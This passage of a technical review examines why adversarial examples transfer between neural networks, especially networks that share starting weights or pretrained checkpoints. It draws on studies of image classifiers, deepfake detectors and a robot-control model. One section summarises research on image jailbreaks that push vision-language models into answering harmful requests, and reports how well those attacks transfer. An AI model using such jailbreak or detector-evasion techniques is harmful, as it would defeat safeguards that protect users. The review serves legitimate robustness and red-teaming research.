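That last figure is far below what Kurakin and colleagues or Na and colleagues found for standard networks with the same ε. The main reason is probably that Wang and colleagues compared four standard networks that each had a different architecture. Their finding that standard networks have almost unrelated sensitivity maps may therefore not hold for two networks with the same architecture. Differences in how the studies scored mistakes on clean inputs also contribute.

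| Standard source and target | Dataset | Iterative attack at ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B | ImageNet | 3% to 9% of images fool the target |
| Inception v3 to Inception v4 | ImageNet | 33% transfer rate |
| Inception v3 to another copy | ImageNet | 41% to 46% transfer rate |
| 20-layer ResNet to another copy | CIFAR10 | 96% to 97% error |

Transfer between networks with different starting weights can thus be nearly absent or nearly complete. A high transfer rate between two networks with the same starting weights is evidence that sharing them matters only if it exceeds the rate for a pair with the same dataset, architecture, training method and budget but different starting weights. Where that rate is already 97%, shared starting weights can add at most three percentage points, so their effect would be hard to detect.

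### A shared perturbation has to exist

Most explanations of why independently trained networks share weaknesses look to what the networks have in common, which is the data and the task.

The most general explanation is a theorem. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images. The generator takes a list z of d independent, normally distributed random numbers and turns it into an image, and moving z by a distance t changes the image by at most L · t. Suppose also that two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of images, and that neither assigns much more than half of all images to one class. Then the probability that a random image has a perturbation of length η or less that changes both classifiers' answers is at least

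1 − 1.25 · e^(−η²/2L²) − 2δ

For two classifiers with 5% error each, δ is at most 0.1. With η = 2L, the probability is then at least 63%.

The proof uses the fact that, under a normal distribution, nearly all points lie within a distance of about 2 of any region that contains at least half of the probability, however large d is. Fawzi and colleagues apply this to the region where neither classifier outputs a given class. Almost every image that both classifiers put in that class is close to this region, so one short step changes both answers. The typical length of z grows as √d. With L = 1 and images scaled to the same typical length as z, the step is about a fifth of the image's length for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000.

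The theorem proves that a shared perturbation exists, but an attack on one network may never find it. The perturbations it allows are also large. For CIFAR10 and a generator with d = 100, the single-classifier version of the bound guarantees that a perturbation with 10% of the image's norm can fool any classifier on a quarter of images. The standard networks that Fawzi and colleagues tested failed at about 0.02%, and an adversarially trained one at 0.2%. Real networks are therefore far more fragile than the theorem requires, and it doesn't explain why they would share the extra fragility. It also gives the same guarantee for all pairs of classifiers with the same δ, so it can't explain why some of those pairs share more perturbations than others.

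### Overlapping subspaces and nearby boundaries

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how many separate directions of attack two networks share in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. They looked for mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fool the source network. Under the linear approximation, with a limit on each perturbation's overall length, a perturbation succeeds only if its cosine with the gradient is at least some threshold, 1/k. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so there can be at most k² such perturbations, rounded down. For k = 4, the maximum is 16.

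For two fully connected networks of different depth trained on MNIST, an average of 44 directions fooled the source, which corresponds to k between 6 and 7. About 25 of these also fooled the target, and random mixtures of the directions fooled it 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the source and only 2 of these also fooled the target, although random mixtures still fooled it 63% of the time.

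Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance to each network's decision boundary, the surface where its predicted class changes. On MNIST, the source network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from an image in an adversarial direction, and the target network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the source's. An attack that moves the image 5 units in that direction easily crosses both. One-step adversarial training of the target increased the gap to 0.63, which was still too small to stop transfer. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close in random directions and in the direction of images from other classes, so the networks separate the classes similarly in general, not just in adversarial directions.

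These measurements describe what networks share but not where it comes from. A further experiment, on telling threes from sevens, suggests that it comes from the data. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average three and the average seven, then shifted every image 4 units towards the other class along the difference between the two averages. They chose this perturbation without using any network, yet it harmed all four types of model.

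| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

Any accurate linear or quadratic classifier for this task must rely to some extent on the difference between the class averages, so this weakness comes from the data. The convolutional network relied on that difference least, which is consistent with convolutional networks sharing few directions.

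The same paper has a counterexample to the idea that accurate, fragile models always share their weaknesses. Tramèr and colleagues altered two central pixels so that they had opposite signs in every image of a three and the same sign in every image of a seven. A quadratic model can tell the digits apart by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear model can't use them. Before the change, perturbations transferred between the two models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but neither one's perturbations worked on the other. The sum of the two perturbations fooled both models. A shared perturbation therefore existed, as in the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues, but attacking a single model did not find it. For a perturbation to transfer, the two models have to use the same patterns in the data.

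### Predictive patterns that people don't notice

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that many of these patterns are real but fragile regularities. For example, a collection of images may contain faint textures that predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. People don't notice these textures, but networks learn them because training reinforces anything predictive. Two networks trained on the same data would learn many of the same textures, whatever their starting weights, so one perturbation would reverse those textures for both.

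Their best-known test, which Gorton and Lewis (2025) recount in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, uses deliberately mislabelled images. For example, the experimenters perturb an image of a dog so that a network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat". A new network trained on such images classifies clean images correctly. The training labels look wrong to a person, so the new network must have learned from patterns in the perturbations, and those patterns must also be present in images of real cats.

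This is good evidence that perturbations carry useful information and that a second network can learn it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, where many other clues are available to a network. The linear and quadratic models in the counterexample above were trained on the same data but learned to use different clues. Two networks with the same architecture presumably learn more similar clues, but the mislabelling test doesn't measure how much more similar. Gorton and Lewis have a different interpretation of the result, in which a perturbation activates a mixture of useful internal features that interfere with one another, and the new network learns those features from the mixture.

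### Interference between features in superposition

Superposition is a way for a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in a layer's activations. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others. This interference is small for ordinary images because they activate few features at once. An attacker can weakly activate many features, chosen so that their interference adds up.

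Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used this idea to predict when perturbations transfer. For example, suppose a toy network represents four classes in two dimensions, placed like the points of a compass, with A east, B north, C west and D south. To turn an A into a B, an attacker has to push the activations north-west. The attacker can do this by removing evidence for A and adding evidence for B, or by adding evidence for C and removing evidence for D.

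A second network has the same directions for A and B, but its direction for C is south and its direction for D is west. The best attack on this network removes evidence for C and adds evidence for D. When the first network's perturbation is applied to the second network, it gains as much from A and B as it loses from C and D, so its net effect is zero. The two networks are equally accurate and equally fragile, and their perturbations are perpendicular.

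The data can determine which layout a network learns. If A and C often occur together, the first layout works poorly because their opposite directions cancel out, so training favours the second layout from any starting weights. If all combinations are equally common, the data don't favour either layout.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this on small networks that pass evidence for several classes through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. For each of three kinds of data, they measured transfer between 45 pairs of networks with different random seeds. With independent inputs, 5% of attacks transferred. When inputs came in pairs that tended to be active together, 33% transferred. When the data correlations arranged all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical layouts, up to rotation, and 98% of attacks transferred. PGD perturbations closely matched the direction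 predicted from the layout, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

The evidence from real image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR10 and three other datasets, with five seeds per setting, and compared the angles between class directions in the final layer. These angles correlated between seeds at 0.80 to 0.99, so the data largely determine the layout of the classes. But the layout predicted the structure of attacks well only in very narrow networks. On CIFAR10, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of an attack on the other classes was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 59% accuracy compared with 89% for the ten-dimensional one. Strong weight decay,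 a penalty on large weights, also raised the correlation, from 0.14 to 0.79, without explicitly narrowing the layer.

Gorton and Lewis studied the link between superposition and vulnerability in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased both superposition and vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced both. They also applied sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activations down into separate features, to ResNet18 on ImageNet. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of the network, which would be expected if those versions have less superposition. If they do, adversarially trained networks lack part of what attacks on standard networks exploit, which would help explain why attacks transfer poorly between the two kinds. In the toy networks, however, the arrangement of features looked very similar before and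 after adversarial training, which would predict some transfer.

Of these explanations, superposition most clearly allows the random draw to affect the layout of features. When the data don't determine that layout, something else must, and in the independent-input experiment the networks differed only in their random seed.

### Alignment after one training step

Two networks can also develop similar adversarial directions before they have learned anything useful. In *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, BenShmuel (2022) trained pairs of networks from independent random weights and measured the angle between their adversarial directions after every training step. The main example used fully connected networks trained to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR10. Each network trained on its own batches of 128 images.

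At the start, the average angle over 100 test images was close to 90°, as expected for unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions. After one step of Adam, a common optimizer, it had fallen below 40°. Both networks still had 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. One began to improve only at the third step and the other at the tenth. BenShmuel saw similar early alignment in convolutional networks, and in networks that learned to tell goldfish from white sharks in ImageNet.

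The cause seems to be in the first layer. Each unit j there computes a weighted sum wⱼ · x of the pixel values. By the chain rule, one training step changes its weights by

Δwⱼ ∝ − Σ cⱼₙ xₙ

where the sum runs over the images xₙ in the batch, and cⱼₙ is the rate at which the loss on image n changes with the unit's output. The change is thus a weighted sum of training images. Photographs have a lot in common, such as overall brightness and smooth variation between neighbouring pixels, so these sums resemble one another even when they come from different images, units or networks.

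The input gradient is a weighted sum of the first-layer weights. Once each network's update to these weights is larger than their random starting values, the gradients of both networks lie mostly along the direction that the updates share.

BenShmuel measured both links after single steps of plain gradient descent with batches of 30 images. On average, the updates of two units were 73° to 75° apart within one network and 74° to 76° apart across two different networks. Random directions would be about 89° apart. The adversarial directions were 66° to 73° from the updated weights. An angle of 74° corresponds to a cosine of only 0.28, but the input gradient sums contributions from many units, so their common part accumulates while their differences partly cancel.

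Adam strengthens the effect because its first step changes every weight by about the full learning rate, however small the gradient is. In the main example, the learning rate was 0.01. With 3,072 inputs, common initialization schemes give first-layer weights a typical size of 0.01 to 0.03, so one step replaces much of their random starting values. Plain gradient descent takes smaller first steps, and BenShmuel found a weaker effect with it.

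These angles do not quite measure transfer. BenShmuel replaced every angle a above 90° with 180° − a, so a reported 40° can also mean 140°, and a perturbation at 140° would lower the second network's loss. Networks that are still guessing also have no correct predictions worth attacking. The result shows that training soon brings the gradients of two networks closer to the same line, but it does not show that perturbations computed at that stage would fool either network.

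The early alignment may last. BenShmuel trained two pairs of convolutional networks to tell aeroplanes from cars, one pair with a learning rate of 0.01 and the other with 0.0001. Both pairs reached about the same accuracy, but the angle between the two networks' adversarial directions still differed greatly from one pair to the other. BenShmuel suspects that the first few training steps move the networks in a similar direction. However, the learning rate affects every step, so the comparison can't show whether the difference comes from the first few steps or from the whole of training. A cleaner test would use the higher rate for the first few steps only.

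If early steps matter this much, the optimizer affects how much of the starting weights survives training. Large first steps would overwrite more of those weights and make independent networks more alike, so sharing starting weights would add less similarity. Na and colleagues used gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of 0.1, and BenShmuel's results don't show how strongly that combination would make independent networks alike on a ten-class task.

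## Transfer between networks that start from the same weights

Researchers say networks have "the same initialization" both when they share only their random starting weights and when they share a long period of training. Several experiments suggest that perturbations transfer better between networks with a common start. Most of these networks shared some training, so the benefit may not come from the random weights.

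### Three meanings of "the same initialization"

In the narrowest sense, two networks start from the same weights when both training runs load the same random weights, which contain no information about the task. Differences in data order, augmentation, loss function or rounding then make the trained networks differ. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (2021) compares networks that start this way.

Two networks can also start from the same partly trained checkpoint. An experimenter trains one network on the task for a while, saves its weights, and continues training from them in two different ways. The resulting networks share a random initialization and all the training before the split. Na and colleagues used this kind of start.

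In a third sense, two networks start from the same pretrained model, whose weights come from training on a different task or a larger dataset. The experimenter usually attaches a new output layer and then fine-tunes the whole network, which means training it on the task of interest. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) compared 60 detectors that began as pretrained models. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) built their models from pretrained parts and also compared checkpoints from a single training run.

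Each meaning of "the same starting weights" needs its own control. If the shared weights are a random draw, the control is a pair of networks that start from different draws. If they are a checkpoint, the control pair starts from two checkpoints that had the same amount of training but came from different draws. If they are a pretrained model, the control pair starts from two models with the same architecture and pretraining data, whose pretraining began from different draws. If the pretraining data also differed, it could explain any difference in transfer.

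### Correlation after a shared checkpoint

Na and colleagues trained two 56-layer ResNets on CIFAR10 from the same starting weights. The first used ordinary one-step adversarial training. The second added "pivot loss", a term that penalizes the distance between the network's internal representations of a perturbed image and the clean original. They trained a third 56-layer network with ordinary one-step adversarial training from different starting weights. They then repeated the experiment with 110-layer networks.

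They computed basic iterative perturbations for 128 random test images on each network and plotted the average correlation between networks against the budget ε. They describe the correlation as high for networks with the same starting weights, but give no number in the text. For networks with different starting weights, the correlation was lower in deeper ones.

Both networks started from the kind of 10-epoch checkpoint mentioned in the first section, which Na and colleagues introduced after noticing that initialization slightly affected their results. With batches of 128 images, 10 epochs take about 3,900 training steps, or 4% of the 94,000 in a full run. The learning rate stayed at its highest value, 0.1, for more than 40,000 steps after the split, so there was plenty of time for the two networks to diverge. Their perturbations still remained similar, which could be due to the random initial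 weights, the 10 epochs of shared training, or both.

Na and colleagues compared only one pair of networks of each kind at each depth, so averaging over many images can't show how much the correlation would change if they trained the networks again. They also don't say whether networks with the same starting weights saw the training images in the same order. A shared order might have made them more alike.

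The two networks with the same starting weights also had different loss functions, while the two with different starting weights had the same one. Different loss functions should make perturbations less alike, so this difference is unlikely to explain the high correlation between the networks with the same starting weights.

Na and colleagues write that they had "conjectured" this result from the work of Kurakin and colleagues, which supports it only indirectly. Kurakin and colleagues started many experiments from the same partly trained model, which they had trained on clean images for 10,000 of about 150,000 steps before adversarial training began. But they measured transfer only between networks that they had trained independently from scratch. The conjecture probably rests on Kurakin and colleagues' suggestion that iterative attacks overfit to a network's specific parameters. If the attacks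 do overfit in this way, networks with similar parameters should share more iterative perturbations, and starting from the same weights can keep parameters similar.

### Accuracy after a shared checkpoint

An appendix to the same paper tests whether sharing starting weights makes an attack more successful, which the correlations alone don't show. Using 20-layer networks, Na and colleagues trained a standard network, an adversarially trained network and an adversarially trained network with pivot loss, all from one checkpoint. They then trained the same three kinds from a different checkpoint. The table gives the target's accuracy at ε = 16, so a lower number means stronger transfer. Each row uses a single trained network as the source.

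| Source → target | Iterative, shared start | Iterative, different starts | One-step, shared start | One-step, different starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → adversarial | 51.5% | 61.2% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Standard → pivot | 48.9% | 61.6% | 58.1% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial → standard | 45.9% | 54.8% | 27.4% | 33.9% |
| Pivot → standard | 44.7% | 54.3% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
| Adversarial → pivot | 13.4% | 27.7% | 89.3% | 88.2% |
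| Pivot → adversarial | 18.2% | 30.4% | 81.8% | 84.5% |

Iterative perturbations transferred better in all six rows when the networks started from the same weights. The target's accuracy was 9 to 14 percentage points lower, 11 on average. For one-step perturbations, the average difference was about 4 points, and in two rows the shared starting weights made transfer slightly worse.

As in the toy example in the first section, iterative perturbations depend on more of a network's details, so their transfer can improve more if shared starting weights preserve those details. One-step attacks between the adversarially trained networks were very weak, so any effect on them would be small. Even without those two rows, the average difference is larger for iterative attacks (10 points) than for one-step attacks (5 points).

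The targets in the two conditions were different networks, so those with the shared start may simply have been easier to fool. Na and colleagues' main experiment provides a partial check, because they attacked two of the same targets both from sources that shared the target's starting weights and from sources that didn't. The standard target's accuracy was 45.9% when the adversarially trained source shared its start and 60.1% when it didn't. The adversarially trained target's accuracy was 51.5% when the standard source shared its start and 55.8% when it didn't. The shared start made the attack stronger in both cases, though only by about 4 points in the second.

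These differences are larger than most of the variation between individual networks. When Na and colleagues swapped the roles of two networks trained by the same methods from different starting weights, the target's accuracy changed by 1 to 5 points. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images adds very little uncertainty. But the six comparisons are not independent, because they all use the same few networks from two checkpoints. Establishing the size of the effect would require more checkpoints.

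Training method affected transfer more than the shared start did. An iterative attack transferred between two adversarially trained networks with different starts left the target with 25% to 29% accuracy. An attack transferred between a standard and an adversarially trained network left it with 46% to 52%, even when both came from the same checkpoint. The shared start also increased transfer most where the training methods were similar. White-box iterative attacks reduced every target's accuracy to zero. The shared start closed about half of the gap between transferred and white-box attacks from adversarial to pivot, and about a sixth to a fifth of it between standard and adversarially trained networks.

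The appendix has no pair of separately trained networks that share both starting weights and training method, because in those cells the source and target are the same network. Transfer between such a pair would presumably be even stronger, except between standard networks, where it was already nearly complete with different starting weights.

Na and colleagues also conclude that attacks tend to be more successful between networks with the same initialization. They again cite Kurakin and colleagues, but their own numbers support the conclusion better.

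### Deepfake detectors with a shared pretrained model

Mamede and colleagues examined pretrained starts on a much larger scale. They pretrained one version of each of six architectures on ImageNet photographs and used another pretrained on face recognition. They fine-tuned each version separately on five sets of real and manipulated face images, which gave 60 detectors and 3,540 ordered pairs of different source and target networks.

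They made perturbations at ε = 8 with two attacks, AutoAttack and CW–EOT. AutoAttack combines several search methods. CW–EOT, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, searches for a perturbation that still works after small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. An attack succeeds if the target correctly identifies a manipulated image but classifies the perturbed version as real. Both attacks succeeded on more than 99% of images when the source was also the target.

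Mamede and colleagues estimated how much each shared characteristic added to the success rate while holding the others fixed. The table gives their estimates in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | CW–EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.3 (18.9 to 25.8) | 13.5 (9.7 to 17.3) |
| Pretraining | 9.4 (7.6 to 11.2) | 21.3 (16.4 to 26.1) |
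| Fine-tuning data | 3.2 (1.7 to 4.7) | 19.0 (14.6 to 23.5) |

Neither of the first two rows directly measures the effect of shared starting weights. Two detectors have the same starting weights only if they share both the backbone and the pretraining. The pretraining estimate averages 870 matched comparisons, but in 750 of them the source and target have different backbones and so can't have the same weights. Most of that estimate therefore reflects shared pretraining data. The backbone estimate averages 90 comparisons, and in 50 of them the two detectors have different pretraining.

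The published averages do, however, limit what the success rate could be when detectors share both a backbone and pretraining. Under AutoAttack, attacks transferred between detectors with different pretraining only 2% of the time in one direction and 3% in the other. Of these 1,800 pairs, 300 have the same backbone. Even if every success came from those 300 pairs, their average rate could be at most 18%. But sharing a backbone raises the rate by 22 points on average across matched and mismatched pretraining, so the rate must be much higher for pairs that share both.

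The next table extends this calculation to all four groups. The ranges allow for rounding in the published figures. They are also based on the assumptions that a shared backbone never makes transfer worse and that fine-tuning data matters as little in each group as it does overall.

| Source and target share | Ordered pairs | Implied success under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone and pretraining (same starting weights) | 240 | 35% to 55% |
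| Backbone only | 300 | 2% to 18% |
| Pretraining only | 1,500 | 5% to 9% |
| Neither | 1,500 | 0% to 3% |

Sharing the pretraining adds at least 17 points for detectors with the same backbone and at most about 9 for detectors with different backbones. This difference suggests that inheriting the same weights has an effect beyond that of having the same pretraining data. The averages for CW–EOT are too loose for a similar calculation.

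Even this comparison does not isolate the effect of shared starting weights. Two networks with the same backbone might learn such similar features from ImageNet, even with different random seeds, that perturbations transfer between them equally well without the networks ever having the same weights. Mamede and colleagues could not test this because they had only one pretrained model for each combination of backbone and pretraining. They also trained each detector only once, always with the same random seed, so they could not measure how much transfer varies between runs.

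They suggest that fine-tuning doesn't erase the sensitivities a network acquires in pretraining. They also propose that a shared backbone makes networks respond similarly to small changes in an image, that shared data leads them to rely on similar clues, and that the two attacks exploit these similarities to different degrees. They did not measure gradients or internal representations to test these explanations.

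*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) reports a smaller comparison, of models that label what has changed between two aerial or satellite images. The highest transfer rate between two different models was 26.59%, from CPGNet to BGSNet, which have the same type of encoder (the part that extracts features from the images). The rate in the other direction was only 12.76%. Models with the same type of encoder often start from the same pretrained weights, so here too either the shared design or the shared weights could explain the result.

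### How further training weakens a shared start

Shared starting weights may matter less as networks continue to train. Schaeffer and colleagues studied this in vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and respond in text. They tested whether an image that made one model answer harmful requests also worked on another. A separate language model scored how harmful and useful the answers were, from 0% to 100%.

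Adversarial images that worked on one model generally had no effect on others, even when the two models shared a pretrained vision network or language model. Schaeffer and colleagues then tested models that started with the same vision network, the same language model and the same random weights in the connector, a small network that passes image information to the language model.

| What differed after the identical start | Score on the attacked model | Score on the other model | Score without the attack |
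|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training data | about 87.5% | 40% to 60% | about 15% |
| Three epochs of training instead of one | about 87.5% | about 40% | about 30% |
| Two training stages instead of one | succeeded | no transfer | not stated |

The attack kept between a third and three-fifths of its effect on the other models when they were trained with extra data, measured as the rise above the score without the attack. It kept about a sixth after two more epochs on the same data. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested checkpoints at 1.25, 1.5 and 2 epochs, and found that transfer declined as training went on. In this last comparison, the attacked model is the checkpoint from which the other continued training, so the two had the same weights until the end of the first epoch.

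Starting from the same weights doesn't guarantee any transfer. One-stage training adjusts the connector and the language model together, while two-stage training adjusts the connector alone first and then both. Even attacks on eight closely related models failed to transfer to the two-stage model. This may be because the connector has already learned a different way to present images by the time the language model begins to change, but Schaeffer and colleagues did not establish the cause.

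These results may not apply directly to image classifiers, where perturbations often transfer even between networks with different starting weights. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation. Suppose one network represents an image by two numbers, (h₁, h₂), and outputs h₁. Another represents the same image by (−h₂, h₁) and outputs the second number, h₁. The two networks give the same output for every image, so any change to the image changes both outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first number in each representation raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second network's output unchanged.

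An attack that depends on a network's internal representation therefore transfers only if the two networks' representations are aligned. If attacks on vision-language models mainly depend on these representations, starting from the same weights could help the attacks transfer by keeping the representations aligned, and further training could gradually undo this. Attacks on classifiers would depend less on alignment.

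*TRAP* (2026) reports a comparable loss of transfer for MolmoAct, a model that controls robots. An attack computed on a fine-tuned version succeeded 48.05% of the time on that version and 18.39% of the time on the pretrained version without the same fine-tuning, or about 38% as often. The comparison includes no models that started from different pretrained weights, so it can't show how much of the remaining transfer is due to shared starting weights.

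### Networks that share only a random draw

In *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, each network is a subnetwork of the same randomly initialized ResNet18. A search selects which weights to keep and leaves them at their initial values. On CIFAR10, subnetworks that kept different fractions of the weights had notably higher accuracy under attacks computed on one another than under attacks computed on themselves.

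A shared random draw of weights therefore doesn't give networks all the same weaknesses. But this result compares transferred attacks with white-box attacks, which are normally stronger whatever the starting weights. Attacks might have transferred even less well between subnetworks from different random draws. These networks are also unusual, because selecting weights is quite different from adjusting them by gradient descent.

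The evidence from ordinary training is limited to clean images. Summers and Dinneen found that networks with the same starting weights disagreed on these images about as often as networks with different starting weights. This suggests that the starting weights have little lasting influence on predictions, but their influence on perturbations could be larger.

### Different draws and shared draws

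Some studies appear to show that starting weights don't affect transfer. In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks of each type with different random seeds. They used each network as a source against the other nine, giving 90 ordered pairs. The table gives the average transfer rate and its standard deviation for PGD on CIFAR10 at ε = 8.

| Architecture | Trained with gradient descent | Trained with Adam |
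|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 89.9% ± 1.1 | 98.2% ± 0.3 |
| VGG11 | 58.6% ± 1.7 | 51.8% ± 4.3 |
| VGG11 with batch normalization | 83.0% ± 1.1 | 49.1% ± 2.3 |

The rates vary little between seeds, and Ravikumar and colleagues conclude that initialization has no significant effect on transfer. But the two networks in every pair had different seeds, so the experiment shows only that it makes little difference which two seeds the attacker and defender use. It did not test whether transfer would increase if both used the same seed.

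Suppose the transfer rate were exactly 60% for every pair of networks with different draws of starting weights. The standard deviation would be zero, and no draw would be better than any other, but two networks trained separately from the same draw could still have a transfer rate of 60%, or 95%. Ravikumar and colleagues trained only one network from each seed, so the only same-seed pairs consisted of a network and itself, and they rightly left those out.

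To make the missing comparison, an experimenter could train a second network from each of the ten draws of starting weights, using a different data order, and then compare transfer rates for the 20 ordered pairs that share a draw with those for the pairs that don't. Architectures with an intermediate transfer rate would be the most informative, because their rates have room to increase.

BenShmuel suggests that Adam makes independent networks more alike early in training. If that similarity lasted and determined how well perturbations transfer, networks trained with Adam should have higher transfer rates than those trained with gradient descent. In the table, this is true for ResNet18, but for VGG11 with batch normalization, the rate with Adam is 34 points lower.

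Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Ravikumar and colleagues. They trained 102 VGG19 networks on CIFAR10 that differed only in their random starting weights, and used two as sources and 100 as targets. For each of 100 images, they computed 100 perturbations on each source with matching attack settings. They then checked whether the matching perturbations from the two sources had the same result on each target.

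The results agreed in 80% of cases for untargeted attacks and 82% for targeted ones, mostly because neither source's perturbation transferred. Katzir and Elovici report agreement of only 27% and 14% after excluding perturbations that never transferred. Two unrelated coin tosses agree half the time, so these figures probably count only the cases in which at least one of the two perturbations worked. If so, both untargeted perturbations fooled the target in about 7% of all cases, and exactly one did in 20%.

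The source's random draw therefore strongly affects which individual perturbations transfer. The averages that Ravikumar and colleagues found can still be stable, because two sources can fool a target equally often but on different images.

The attacks were also very different. Katzir and Elovici's perturbations move inputs only just past the source's decision boundary. In the terms of the second section, k is close to 1, so transfer requires a correlation close to 1 unless the target is easier to fool. Ravikumar and colleagues saw the same weakness with DeepFool, which looks for a very small perturbation that succeeds. Its transfer rate between ResNet18 networks trained with gradient descent was 5.5%, compared with 89.9% for PGD.

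Like Ravikumar and colleagues, Katzir and Elovici did not test a source and target that started from the same weights. Their results suggest that shared starting weights might matter most for perturbations that only just work on the source. Such perturbations are sensitive to small differences between networks, so they should benefit more from anything that keeps the networks alike.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), adversarial examples computed on a copy of the detector retrained with a different seed still fooled the original, but less well than examples computed on the original itself. Examples computed on a copy with the same starting weights might fall somewhere between the two, but the experiment did not include such a copy.

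### Distance between final weights

Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, looked at the final weights instead of the starting ones. They trained pairs of convolutional networks on MNIST for 10 epochs, with a loss term that pushed the squared distance between the two sets of weights toward targets ranging from 1,000 to 3,000. Larger one-step perturbations transferred better, but the transfer rate was unrelated to the distance between the networks.

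If a shared start helps only by keeping final weights close together, this looks like evidence against it. However, distance between weights is a poor measure of how differently two networks behave. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

y = max(0, 3x₁) + 2 · max(0, 3x₂)

Swapping the two hidden units, along with their output weights, leaves y unchanged for every input, so all perturbations still transfer perfectly. The squared distance between the two lists of weights is nevertheless 38, because six weights have changed places. A layer with many units has an enormous number of these rearrangements, so networks can have very different weights and still be vulnerable to the same perturbations.

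Wiedeman and Wang found a similarity of this kind. In one example, a linear formula applied to one network's late features predicted the other's almost perfectly (R² = 0.991). Training networks to have less correlated features reduced transfer considerably, though the reduction was smaller for larger perturbations.

Their experiment also set the final distance between the networks directly, regardless of their starting weights. The extra loss term kept even the closest pairs apart, so the results don't cover networks that remain close because they started from the same weights. They also used one-step attacks, the kind that benefited least from a shared checkpoint in Na and colleagues' experiments.

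## Why the same starting weights would give the same vulnerabilities

Na and colleagues found similar perturbations in networks that shared a start, but they did not explain in detail how the start could have this effect. The natural argument has three premises:

1. Two networks that train from the same weights end up computing similar functions.
2. Networks that compute similar functions have similar input gradients.
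3. Networks with similar input gradients at the clean image have similar iterative perturbations.

All three hold in some cases and fail in others. The first two are not always necessary, because part of a network's input gradient can come directly from its starting weights.

### From the same weights to the same function

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how far a start determines where training ends. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and augmentation. They then mixed the two sets of final weights:

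θ(α) = α · θ₁ + (1 − α) · θ₂

If the error stays flat as α goes from 0 to 1, the networks are linearly connected, meaning that both lie in the same region of low loss. If the error rises in between, a barrier separates them. Frankle and colleagues ignored rises of less than 2 percentage points. The table shows how long the copies had to train together before the barrier disappeared.

| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed | Share of the full run |
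|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | none | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

LeNet was the only network for which a shared random draw was enough to avoid a barrier. For the others, copies that shared only the draw had a barrier so high that the mixed network did no better than guessing. On CIFAR10, Frankle and colleagues also gave the copies a full-length run after the split, and the results hardly changed, so the barrier did not disappear at later k just because the copies had less time left to move apart.

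Na and colleagues used a 10-epoch checkpoint, taken at about step 3,900 of 94,000 (4% of training). ResNet-20 became stable earlier, at step 2,000 (3% of training), with the same batch size and initial learning rate. Na and colleagues' networks that started from the same checkpoint therefore probably ended in the same low-loss region, while networks that shared only their random initial weights probably would not have. This is uncertain because the correlations came from networks with 56 and 110 layers, which may take longer to become stable, and because the two networks in each pair had different loss functions, a larger difference than a change in data order.

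Early training is extremely sensitive to small changes in the weights. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) split a ResNet-20 into two copies, changed the weights of one slightly, and trained both on identical batches with no randomness after the split. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier. Changes of the same size made 0.5% of the way through training produced much lower barriers. By the halfway point, only changes of about 10% of the scale of the initial weights produced any barrier.

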